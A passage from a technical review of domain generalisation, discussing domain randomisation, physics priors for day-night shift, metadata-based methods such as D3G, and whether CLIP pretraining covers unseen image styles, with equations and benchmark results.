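- the noise added to the image

Although the simulated training images did not look realistic, the average error in locating an object was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam pictures of eight geometric shapes. This was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects amid clutter. The error in simulation was lower, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm, and the gap was larger in some cases, such as a partly hidden tetrahedron, for which the average error was 3.2 cm.

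The developers also used a good deal of knowledge about the target. They gave the simulator the exact size and shape of each object and a fixed table height. They placed the simulated camera by hand to roughly match the real one, then moved it only within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm and changed its field of view by at most 5%. The experiment shows that random textures and lights can replace knowledge of the real ones, but it provides little evidence about a robot whose camera is in a very different position.

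### Physics of light for day and night

If the developer has an equation for the change, the network may not need examples of it. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, start from a standard model of reflection. The light $E$ that reaches the camera from a point is

$$E = e \cdot \big[(1-\rho)^2 R + \rho\big]$$

where $e$ is the light falling on the point, $R$ is the reflectivity of the material and $\rho$ is the strength of mirror-like reflection. Dimming the light multiplies $E$ everywhere by the same factor. It multiplies the slope of $E$ across the image, $E_x$, by that factor too, so the ratio

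$$W_x = \frac{E_x}{E}$$

does not change. Suppose two neighbouring patches have brightness 100 and 120 by day, and 10 and 12 in a tenth of the light. The difference between them falls from 20 to 2, but relative to their average brightness it is 18% both times. Lengyel and colleagues put a layer at the front of the network that computes such ratios for brightness and colour, and the rest of the network sees only the result. The layer also learns how much to smooth the image, because fine detail is more easily lost in noise.

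The networks were trained on 1,000 daytime photographs of each of ten kinds of object and tested on 300 of each by day and by night. Using the physics raised accuracy at night from the ordinary network's 48.3% to 59.7%, and accuracy by day from 80.4% to 81.5%. The ordinary network had been trained with random changes of brightness, contrast and colour, so the physics improved accuracy beyond what standard augmentation achieved.

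Ignoring more kinds of change did not help further. Three other versions of the layer, which also ignore shadows and in some cases the colour of the light or shiny reflections, reached only 50.5% to 53.4% at night and did worse than the ordinary network by day. Shadows and colours contain information about objects, so a network that ignores them has less information to use. Even the best version was 22 points less accurate at night than by day. Night photographs also have headlights, lit windows and camera noise, which uniformly dimming a daytime scene does not produce.

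### Model-based domain generalisation

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, turn the premises into a general training method. They suppose that behind all domains there is one underlying distribution $P(x, y)$, for instance of cells and their diagnoses, and make two assumptions about every domain $d$, seen or unseen:

1. The inputs in domain $d$ are transformed versions $g_d(x)$ of the underlying inputs. Each hospital's stains and scanners, for example, turn the same kinds of cells into different pictures.
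2. The transformation leaves the relation to the label intact, so that $P_d(y \mid g_d(x)) = P(y \mid x)$.

Together these reduce the problem to one distribution, because the risk in any domain becomes an average over $P$:

$$R_d(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(g_d(x)),\, y)\big]$$

The goal is to minimise the largest of these risks over all domains. If the predictor also gives the same output for every version of an input, its risk is the same in every domain and there is no maximum left to search for. What remains is a constrained problem:

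$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g_d(x)) = f(x) \;\text{ for every } x \text{ and } d$$

IRM requires a stable relation across whole domains, whereas this constraint applies to each image separately. Exact equality is too strict for a neural network, so Robey and colleagues allow a small average difference between the two outputs. During training, the weight on the constraint rises while the difference is too large and falls once the difference is small enough.

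Nobody can write a formula for how one laboratory's stain differs from another's. Robey and colleagues therefore learn the transformations from the source domains. They train an image-translation network that separates an image into content and appearance, then redraws the content with a random appearance. The classifier must give similar outputs for the original and redrawn images.

| Dataset | Pooled training | Model-based method |
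|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours, unseen hospital) | 73.3% | 94.8% |
| FMoW (land use from above) | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| PACS, average | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| PACS, sketches as target | 74.8% | 85.2% |
| PACS, art as target | 83.2% | 80.6% |

The large gain on Camelyon17 fits the assumptions. Images from different hospitals differ mainly in colour and brightness, and this variation can be learned from the source hospitals' images. The small gain on FMoW is also unsurprising, since changing the style of an image of one region does not give it another region's buildings. The assumptions are sufficient for the theory but not necessary for success in practice, since the method also did well on Colored MNIST, which violates the second assumption.

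Learning the transformations weakens the assumption that their family is known. But the network can reproduce only the kinds of change that appear among the source domains, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be expected to cover all the changes in unseen domains.

### What a known family guarantees

Most theory of augmentation concerns accuracy in the source domain. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) shows that augmentation can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs if some classifier in the class is right about every source example and all its transformed versions. For example, one labelled image of a car also gives the label for every rotation of that image.

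Augmentation can do harm if no classifier in the class fits all the transformed versions. In one of their examples, the classifiers can use only the background of a picture, and in the source every land bird is on land and every water bird is on water. A single photograph is enough to find the rule that works in the source. If augmentation swaps backgrounds, each bird appears on both, so the rule and its opposite are each right half the time and the learner cannot choose between them. This harms accuracy in the source, but a rule based on the background would fail anyway in a target where land birds often appear over water.

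Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, give a guarantee for the targets themselves. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the known family, and let $R_g(f)$ be the error of $f$ when $g$ transforms every source input and the labels stay the same. Their learner picks the classifier whose worst error over the family is lowest on the training data. With enough examples, and with high probability, the result satisfies

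$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} R_g(\hat f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} R_g(f) + \varepsilon$$

For $k$ transformations and a class of VC dimension $v$, the number of source examples needed is at most of the order of

$$\frac{v + \log k + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of transformations. In the earlier worst-case result for $k$ unrelated hospitals, the data needed grew in proportion to $k$, because each hospital had to supply its own patients. Here the developer can make $k$ versions of every example. If the transformations are linear in the pixels, as shifts and masks are, a fully connected neural network needs no more examples than in ordinary single-domain learning, even when there are infinitely many transformations.

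The guarantee can be no better than the lowest worst-case error any classifier can achieve across the family. If the task is to tell 6s from 9s and the family includes a half turn, the same image has opposite labels in the upright and inverted domains, as with the earlier pair of targets, so the lowest achievable worst-case error is 50%.

Plain augmentation does not always achieve this guarantee, because it minimises the average error over the family of transformations, just as pooled training does over the sources. Montasser and colleagues address this by retraining repeatedly, each time with more weight on the transformations that caused the most errors.

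Minimising the worst-case error can fail to separate good rules from bad ones when the family of transformations is too broad. If a developer adds a blur so heavy that every rule can only guess, the worst error is 50% for all of them, and a rule that also guesses on sharp images counts as optimal. For such cases, Montasser and colleagues propose aiming for low error on as many transformations as possible.

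The guarantee covers a target only when one transformation acts on the whole source population, or when chance decides which transformation acts on each input. It does not cover a clinic that uses a portable scanner only for its sickest patients and another scanner for the rest, even if both scanners are in the family. The classifier's errors with the portable scanner might all fall on the sickest patients and its errors with the other scanner on the rest, so the total error could be twice the guaranteed figure.

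A transformation can also produce the right inputs but imply the wrong labels. Montasser and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, for any two distributions of inputs, some transformation turns one into the other. Suppose source readings are spread evenly from 0 to 50, with patients ill above 40, and the clinic's readings are spread evenly from 50 to 100. Adding 50 to each source reading reproduces the clinic's readings, and so does subtracting each from 100. The first transformation implies that patients at the clinic are ill above 90, and the second that they are ill below 60. Determining which is right requires knowing why the readings differ.

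### Whether broad randomisation makes exact knowledge unnecessary

Supporters of domain randomisation can reply that nobody needs to know exactly how the target domain will differ if the training data vary enough. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Tobin and colleagues succeeded with training images of checkered tables that do not exist in reality, and Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies of object detection in which adding variation helped more than making synthetic images look realistic.

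But randomising known factors does not cover unknown ones. A model trained in a simulator with a million textures and a single lens gets no training images from other lenses. *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022) cites a navigation model that was trained with domain randomisation to find an object in a maze. It succeeded 72% of the time in simulation and 46% in the real world.

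The missing variation can be hard to notice. Synthetic images tend to vary less than photographs in their finest detail, probably because their textures are simpler. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that PASTA, which randomly perturbs the images' frequencies to make up for this, significantly improved detection in real images. Finding the problem required comparing synthetic images with real ones, and a developer who kept adding random lights and colours might never have found it.

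Hofmeijer and colleagues also report that adding a few real images to a synthetic training set often helps a great deal. This may be because real images stop the network from relying on rendering artefacts. If the images come from the target, this is domain adaptation. A developer without target data can use real images from elsewhere, which may reduce the reliance on artefacts but won't show what is peculiar to the target. The review suggests that the gap between synthetic and real data may never close completely, because some real variation is impossible to anticipate.

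As a partial check, Mintun and colleagues propose testing a model on kinds of transformation that were held back from training and do not resemble those used in it. A model that fails is probably relying on a resemblance between the training and test transformations. Passing shows that the model can handle some changes it did not train on, but the test still covers only changes that somebody thought of.

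## The assumption that metadata show how a domain differs

Transforming source images prepares a model for inputs that look different, but it does not help when inputs look the same and people label them differently. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of sentiment ratings, a sentence about readers who had suffered discrimination because of their age. One annotator rated it somewhat negative, one neutral and two very negative. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to predict the same rating for all four annotators, so it can match two of them at most. The paper's classifier predicted "somewhat negative" and matched one. A version that also received a learned code for each annotator matched three.

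A developer who has no data from a domain may still know something about it as a whole, such as an annotator's age, a hospital's altitude or the year. Using these metadata in place of target data requires two assumptions:

- The metadata reveal whatever changes the relation between input and label.
- The source domains show how that relation varies with the metadata, and the same pattern holds at the target's own values.

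### The most that metadata can gain

Zhu and colleagues compare three classifiers, each the best possible for what it may see. The pooled classifier sees only the input $x$, the informed one also sees the metadata $m$, and the fully informed one knows exactly which domain $d$ it is in. Domains come at random from a meta-distribution, and the metadata add nothing once the domain itself is known. The three error rates then always have the same order:

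$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{meta}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{full}}$$

The reason is simply that a classifier can ignore information it does not need.

Suppose two equally common groups of annotators give opposite labels on 20% of sentences and agree on the rest. If we know an annotator's group, we can predict each of their labels with 90% accuracy. The annotators live in two equally populous regions. One group makes up three quarters of the annotators in the first region, and the other group makes up three quarters in the second.

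| The classifier sees | Error on agreed sentences | Error on disputed sentences | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Sentence and region | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Sentence and group | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Knowing the group removes 8 points of error, and knowing the region removes half of that.

Zhu and colleagues prove a minimum gain from two numbers. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest lead that the most probable label has over the next one, given the input and metadata. The drift $\epsilon$ is the chance that the best labels differ when we take a random input and draw two sets of metadata that could accompany it. Then

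$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{meta}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

When the metadata give each annotator's group, $\gamma$ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Two random annotators belong to different groups half the time, and the difference matters for 20% of sentences, so $\epsilon$ = 0.1. The guaranteed gain is 4 points, half the true gain. The bound is much tighter when one group is rare. If the second group makes up only 5% of annotators, the guaranteed gain is 0.76 points and the true gain is 0.8. Almost all of this small average gain goes to the rare group, whose error falls from 26% to 10%.

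These results describe the best possible classifiers, which are based on the true relationship between labels and metadata. A real learner has to estimate that relationship from a limited number of source domains, and the theorem does not cover that step.

### When one classifier is best everywhere

Metadata cannot lower the best possible error if the same function of the input is the best classifier in every domain. Zhu and colleagues call this condition a universal Bayes classifier. Image-style benchmarks such as PACS nearly meet it, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why pooled training is so hard to beat there.

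Metadata can still help a classifier that is too simple to fit every domain with one rule. In one of their examples, inputs in the first domain lie between 0 and 2 and are positive above 1, while inputs in the second lie between 4 and 6 and are positive above 5. A flexible classifier can label both domains correctly without metadata because their inputs don't overlap. A classifier with a single threshold gets half of one domain wrong unless it can use metadata to change the threshold between domains. This advantage of metadata disappears as the classifiers become more flexible.

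Their experiment on PACS mostly fits this. They trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen image model, with or without a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image models pretrained without labels.

| Image model | Small: pooled | Small: with description | Large: pooled | Large: with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
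| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The gains are smaller for the large models, but they do not shrink steadily with size. The medium-sized DINOv3 gained 2.7 points, more than the small one, and all of that gain came from photographs as the target (79.6% to 90.8%). In a linear classifier, the description can only shift each class's score by an amount that is the same for every image in a style, so it cannot change how the classifier weights the image's features.

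### Three ways to use metadata

Suppose a blood marker rises with altitude. Patients are ill if their readings exceed 50 at a hospital at sea level, 55 at one at 500 metres, and 60 at one at 1,000 metres. A clinic at 900 metres has supplied no data, and the right cut-off there is 59.

The simplest method is to treat the metadata as an extra input. Zhu and colleagues minimise the average of the sources' losses, as in pooled training, but the predictor also sees the metadata $m_i$ of source $i$. If $S_i$ is the set of examples from that source, its loss is

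$$\hat R_i(f) = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S_i} \ell\big(f(x, m_i),\, y\big)$$

With altitude as an input, even a linear classifier can learn that the cut-off rises by one for every 100 metres.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, propose a method called D3G, which trains a separate prediction head for each source on top of shared features. In a new domain $t$, it averages the heads' predictions:

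$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

where $a_{dt}$ is the similarity between source $d$ and the target according to their metadata. For the clinic at 900 metres, the weights might be 0.8 for the highest hospital, 0.2 for the middle one and 0 for the lowest. A patient with a reading of 57 is well by the highest hospital's head and ill by the middle one's, so the weighted vote is "well", which is correct. Training includes a rehearsal of this situation. For each source example, the heads of the other sources must also predict the label, weighted by similarity, which helps sources that have little data of their own.

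The similarities between domains combine a fixed part, such as distance on a map, with a part that a small network learns from the metadata. The learned part can correct the fixed part. On satellite images of Asia, for example, it weakened the link between Turkey and nearby Syria and Saudi Arabia, which Yao and colleagues attribute to European influence on Turkish architecture.

The third approach maps metadata to the parameters of a model. *Continuous Domain Generalization* assumes that each domain has a numerical descriptor $z$, and that the relation of label to input changes smoothly with it. If the descriptor is also complete, the best parameters $\theta(z)$ form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as $z$ has. To build a model for a new domain with descriptor $z'$, the method takes the parameters of the nearest source and moves them along this surface. For a single descriptor, the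 step is

$$\theta(z') = \exp\big((z'-z)\,V(z)\big)\,\theta(z)$$

where a neural network computes the matrix $V(z)$, which sets the direction of the move. With several descriptors there is one such step for each. In the altitude example, the method would start from the highest hospital's cut-off of 60 and move it down to 59. The real method works on a compressed version of the parameters, and for larger networks it moves only the last layers. The exponential form matters, at least on a toy problem where two crescent-shaped classes rotate and change size. When the researchers replaced it with a plain linear map, the error rose from 3.2% to 34.8%.

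### The target's own inputs as metadata

When a domain comes with no description, its distribution of inputs, $P_d(x)$, can serve as the metadata. In marginal transfer learning, the predictor takes both an input and the distribution of inputs in its domain. Blanchard and colleagues base this on the hypothesis that the distribution of inputs carries information about how to label them. They prove that their method approaches the best possible error as the number of domains, the number of examples from each and the size of the target sample all grow.

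The method needs unlabelled data from the target, so it is not domain generalisation in the strict sense. It also cannot detect a change that does not alter the input distribution, such as the one at clinic C in the first section. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) remarks that earlier work did not establish when the approach is effective or how to tell that it has failed.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on the Amazon reviews in WILDS, where each reviewer is a domain and the task is to predict the star rating. They trained on 1,252 reviewers and tested on 1,334 others. The metadata were 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, in the hope that writing style would indicate how generously that person rates. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. D3G scored 71.8% on average.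 The gain is small, about as large as the variation between runs of the pooled model (1.1 points).

### A gain of 41 points on known annotators

The same paper reports a far larger gain on the sentiment ratings from the opening example. Pooled training of BERT, a small language model, reached 49.1% accuracy, and D3G reached 54.2%. Adding the annotator's profile to the prompt raised accuracy to 90.5%. The profile had twelve fields, including age, income, politics and where the person grew up.

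The data split is probably most of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues' appendix gives the wording of the prompt but does not state whether the test annotators were new. The training set has 59,235 ratings by 1,481 annotators, and the test set has 1,419 ratings by 878 annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) counts 60,654 ratings in the same dataset, the sum of the two sets, but only 1,481 annotators, the same number as in the training set. Every test annotator must therefore also appear in the training set, typically with about 40 ratings, so the test covered new sentences but no new domains. Deng and colleagues, whose split has the same sizes, confirm that training and test annotators overlap.

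A profile with twelve fields can then identify an individual annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues showed this with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, on five rating tasks, using profiles of age, gender, race and education. For annotators in the training data, adding the profile improved predictions, adding an identification number improved them much more, and adding both was no better than adding the number alone. The profile mainly improved predictions for annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, with little or no gain for those who shared a common profile.

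Knowing who the annotator is helps a great deal in predicting ratings on this dataset. Deng and colleagues found that always guessing an annotator's most frequent rating, without using the sentence, was right 49.5% of the time. Their BERT model, given the sentence but not the annotator's identity, was right 47.1% of the time.

Identity still doesn't explain everything. Deng and colleagues' learned codes for annotators and their rating habits raised BERT to only 64.6% on the same data, 26 points below the result with profiles. One difference is that a profile in the prompt can interact with the sentence's words throughout the network. When Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained a classifier on top, adding the profile raised accuracy from 43.1% to 43.9% with a linear classifier and from 53.9% to 83.4% with a small neural network. This suggests that the model has to combine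 profile and sentence in complicated ways, but it does not explain why a profile identifies an annotator so much better than a dedicated code.

When Orlikowski and colleagues repeated their tests with annotators who were absent from training, the gain from profiles was negligible on all five tasks. The sentiment data had 1,036 training annotators, so a shortage of domains is an unlikely cause there. For new annotators, Deng and colleagues' codes lowered accuracy from 43.9% to between 37.0% and 40.8%. Zhu and colleagues' longer profiles may contain more useful information than four attributes do, but their experiment cannot show whether this is true.

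The theory concerns a new domain whose labels follow a different rule and for which only metadata are available. None of the three experiments tests this case. The annotators were known, the Amazon test used unlabelled text from the target domain, and PACS has almost no posterior drift.

### Results in new domains

The experiments with D3G and continuous domain generalisation used new domains and no target data. Yao and colleagues gave every competing method the metadata as extra features, so the pooled-training column below also shows how well metadata work as an input.

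| Task | Metadata | Pooled training | Best other method | D3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, northern to southern US states (squared error) | Location | 0.445 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Temperature, eastern to western US states (squared error) | Location | 0.328 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
| Land use in Asia (worst-case accuracy) | Location | 26.1% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Land use worldwide (worst-case accuracy) | Location | 34.9% | 37.6% | 39.5% |
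| Whether a molecule binds to a new protein (ranking score) | Relations between proteins | 74.1% | 75.4% | 78.7% |

D3G performed best on every task, but not all of its gain comes from metadata. Averaging the heads with equal weights, which ignores how the domains are related, scored 26.9% on land use in Asia and 76.2% on proteins. This averaging accounts for a little under half of the total gain in both cases.

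These results reverse the ranking on the Amazon reviews, where the extra input beat D3G. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate heads are less robust when there are many domains and few labels in each. A head for one annotator with 40 ratings has little to learn from, whereas a head for a US state can learn from long weather records.

*Continuous Domain Generalization* compares pooled training with two uses of a descriptor. The figures are error rates.

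| Task | Descriptor | Pooled training | Descriptor as extra input | Descriptor mapped to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents (artificial) | Size and rotation | 34.7% | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| Altered digits (artificial) | Rotation, colour and occlusion | 31.8% | 31.7% | 9.5% |
| Land use in new countries | Climate | 37.1% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Subject of a scientific paper | Information about the publisher | 35.6% | 38.1% | 34.7% |
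| Gender in school portraits | Year | 8.6% | 7.4% | 4.8% |

In the artificial tasks, the descriptor lists exactly what the researchers changed, and the gains are very large. The gain is 1.2 points in the land-use task, where climate is only one of many things that differ between countries. Using the descriptor as a plain extra input worsened performance on two of the real tasks. A network trained on 40 or 50 domains can pick up accidental links between descriptor and label, so this result is consistent with the ordering of the three best errors.

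### Incomplete metadata and unfamiliar values

Metadata are useless if they omit what changed. For example, altitude would not help at clinic C, where the cause is a food. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss from incomplete metadata depends on how often the informed and fully informed classifiers disagree, and on how confident the fully informed classifier is when they disagree. Estimating this loss would require labels from the domains in question, so a developer cannot check beforehand whether a profile or a map leaves out something important.

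*Continuous Domain Generalization* tested imperfect descriptors on the crescents by spreading the two true factors over eight numbers and then deleting the numbers one by one. The full method, which learns only from neighbouring domains, got worse gradually, while a version that learned to move between all pairs of domains broke down once key information was gone. Irrelevant metadata also increased the error. Adding five random numbers to the descriptor pushed it above 30% unless the method included a filter that learns which entries to ignore.

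Values outside the training range are a separate problem. Suppose the new clinic is at 3,000 metres and the right cut-off is 80. D3G can only average its heads' predictions, so at best it applies the highest hospital's cut-off of 60 and calls healthy patients with readings between 60 and 80 ill. In Yao and colleagues' own toy experiment, D3G worked in most test domains but not in those without a nearby training domain. The other two methods could extend the trend to 80. They would be wrong if the effect of altitude levelled off at 65, and data from hospitals below 1,000 metres could not show this. Extending a trend sometimes works. In the portrait task, where the researchers trained on the 28 earliest of 40 sampled years and tested on the later ones, the error fell from 8.6% to 4.8%.

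### Too few domains and missing records

Learning how classifiers vary with metadata takes many domains, because each domain supplies only one value of the metadata. Yao and colleagues bound D3G's excess error in a new domain, up to constants, by

$$B + \sqrt{\frac{c}{k\,B^{r}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of sources, $r$ is the number of dimensions in the metadata, $B$ is the distance within which the method counts domains as similar, and $c$ shrinks as each source supplies more data. The bound assumes that domains are spread evenly over the range of the metadata and that similar metadata mean similar classifiers. A large $B$ brings in heads from dissimilar domains, and a small one leaves few heads to average. With the best choice of $B$, halving the bound takes $2^{r+2}$ times as many sources. That is 8 times as many for one kind of metadata, such as altitude, and 32 times as many for three.

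A developer with three hospitals has far fewer domains than that. The three cut-offs may fall on a line when plotted against altitude, but the hospitals may also differ in size, age of patients and brand of test kit, and any of these could explain the cut-offs equally well, so someone has to decide which metadata matter. On land use in Asia, with only 18 countries, the similarities D3G learned without a map gave 21.2%, compared with 26.9% for treating all countries alike. Combining the learned similarities with the map gave the best result, 28.1%.

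Methods that rely on metadata need it for the sources as well as the target. Chen, Zhou and Al Kontar (2026), in *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation*, point out that engineers and doctors describe the system in front of them, such as a machine that vibrates more than usual, but rarely recorded equivalent descriptions for old datasets, and that reconstructing them later is usually infeasible. Their method needs a description only of the target. A large language model takes this description and raw data from several sources, then picks the most relevant source, or none. The learner uses these choices as a first guess about which sources are relevant. The method also needs a small labelled sample from the target, so it is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. Without such a sample, a developer cannot use altitude or test kit to predict how a new clinic will differ if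 the old datasets did not record them.

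## The assumption that pretraining has already covered the target

A developer whose source data contains nothing like the target can start from a model such as CLIP, which others trained on far more data. If the pretraining data included images like the target's, those images would supply the examples that the source data lacks.

The assumption can mean two things. *Coverage* means that the pretraining data contained something like the target. On this reading, CLIP recognises a sketched giraffe because its training set included captioned sketches. *Transfer* means that the model learned features that work beyond its training data. CLIP would then recognise the sketch even if it had trained only on photographs, because it had learned the shape of a giraffe. CLIP should score well on PACS under either reading, but a clinic with a new kind of scanner would have to rely on transfer, because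 images from that scanner have never been on the web.

### Ways to use a pretrained model

The simplest approach is zero-shot use, in which CLIP compares each picture with the class names and the developer ignores the source data. This assumes that CLIP already places pictures from the target domain closest to the right names.

Fine-tuning continues training on labelled source data. It can teach the model things about the task that pretraining missed, but it can also overwrite useful features. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on the five photographic and style datasets in DomainBed. The model averaged 71.5% accuracy zero-shot and 65.5% after pooled training on thousands of labelled examples. The exception was TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset,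 where pooled training raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%.

Several methods therefore keep the fine-tuned model $f$ close to the pretrained model $f_0$. In general form, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat R_i(f) + \lambda\, D(f, f_0)$$

where $D$ measures how far the model has moved and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. MIRO, which Junbum Cha and colleagues proposed in 2022, measures the distance in the network's features. Its penalty grows as the new features lose information that the pretrained ones contained. CLIPood, from Yang Shu and colleagues in 2023, has a loss that draws on the pretrained text encoder, and it also averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Both methods presuppose that the pretrained features suit the target. If they do not, the penalty preserves features that are useless there and makes it harder to learn better ones from the sources.

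Other methods average a network's weights from different steps of fine-tuning. Model parameter averaging (MPA) skips the first few hundred steps and averages the weights from all later ones. SWAD, which appeared in the comparison of invariance methods, is similar but uses source data to choose when to start and stop averaging. Averaging tends to find flat regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights hardly raises the error. Supporters expect that a change of domain will also raise the error only slightly in these regions, which assumes that the shift is fairly mild.

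(Text can also steer a pretrained model towards a described target, or replace the source images altogether, as in PromptStyler. Later sections cover both.)

### CLIP without drawings

One way to separate coverage from transfer is to remove a domain from the pretraining data and retrain the model. An earlier study removed pictures that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well, which seemed to favour transfer. But in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that around 11 million "renditions", such as drawings and paintings, remained in that training set. A model can learn what sketches look like from these even if none duplicates a test image.

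They set out to remove renditions as a whole:

1. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and dropped near-duplicates, which left about 200 million.
2. An annotator labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures with fine texture counted as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, while collages and other mixtures were ambiguous.
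3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labels and made them strict enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted were of the right kind.
4. They kept the 57 million images that passed as natural and called this set LAION-Natural. Another 16 million passed as renditions. Most of the collection passed as neither, and they left it out.
5. They filtered the test sets in the same way, because many contained pictures of the wrong kind.

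They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on LAION-Natural and another on a random sample of equal size from the full 200 million images. The second model controlled for dataset size, since a drop in the first model's accuracy could otherwise have come from having less data. They trained a third model on LAION-Natural with 13 million of its images replaced by renditions.

| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
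|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The paper's main measure is the accuracy of the natural-only model divided by that of the model trained on an equally large random sample. This ratio was around 1 or higher on test sets of natural images and about 0.4 on most sets of renditions.

The drop came from the missing renditions. The filter also removed ambiguous images, but the third model (last row of the table) was trained without those too, and it did slightly better on renditions than the model trained on the random sample. Coverage therefore explains much of CLIP's success with drawings.

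Pretraining coverage does not fully explain accuracy on the target domain. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, so the model transferred something from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. They used a small version of CLIP and studied only one boundary between domains. They expect the result to hold for larger training sets because the ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million images, but the original CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as their largest set.

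### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

A model trained only on photographs has little chance to learn which features persist when the style changes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether a model could learn this from images in other styles. They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs of every class and added different selections of clipart, paintings and other non-photographic images from DomainNet. The test images were always sketches of the same classes, and the model had to choose among all of DomainNet's classes.

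| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles closed just over 40% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. This is real transfer to an unseen domain, and it depends on variety in the training data, much as the theory of many source domains suggests. The results held for other base datasets and image encoders, though all the training sets, at about 0.5 to 10 million images, were far smaller than CLIP's.

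The second and fourth rows are more surprising. Adding sketches of some classes slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, labelling any sketch as one of the classes it had seen as sketches in training. When they used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose by about eight points, which fits this explanation. Similarly, if a training set has infrared images of people and cars but none of deer, a model might label a deer in an infrared image as a person.

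A model trained on varied styles and on DomainNet's quick drawings (crude doodles) of some classes was 50.7% accurate on doodles of those classes and 1.7% accurate on doodles of the rest. Removing words such as "sketch" from the captions brought the final vectors for doodles closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on doodles of the classes it had not seen as doodles fell to 0.7%. Inside the network, doodles still shared fewer neurons with other styles. Kempf and colleagues infer that the model had learned a largely separate way to process doodles, which did not help it with new classes.

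A developer who checks only whether a domain occurs in the pretraining data may be too optimistic, because it also matters which classes occur there.

### The alignment score

Teterwak and colleagues propose a measure of how well pretraining has prepared a model for a particular image. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector $v(x)$ and the text vector $t_y$ of its correct class, taken before any fine-tuning:

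$$s(x, y) = v(x) \cdot t_y$$

The alignment hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model will do well on an image if and only if this score is high. In zero-shot use, the score is almost automatically linked to accuracy, because CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. The hypothesis is more interesting after fine-tuning, which could in principle have taught the model to recognise images it had at first matched badly.

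They compared this score with a more direct measure of coverage, the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. Some test images even had exact copies there, but visual similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. On VLCS, the images with close neighbours were slightly harder (74.8% accuracy against 77.4%). This need not contradict the experiment without drawings, because CLIP can learn little about a test image's class from a near-copy if the caption was about something else.

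The alignment score predicted accuracy much better. To test methods separately on well and poorly aligned images, they divided the DomainBed images as follows:

- They discarded images with a score below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels. This removed 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet.
- They discarded the few images above 0.4, which often had the name of the class written in them.
- They split the rest at 0.21. Images above this score form DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining"), and those below form DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining").

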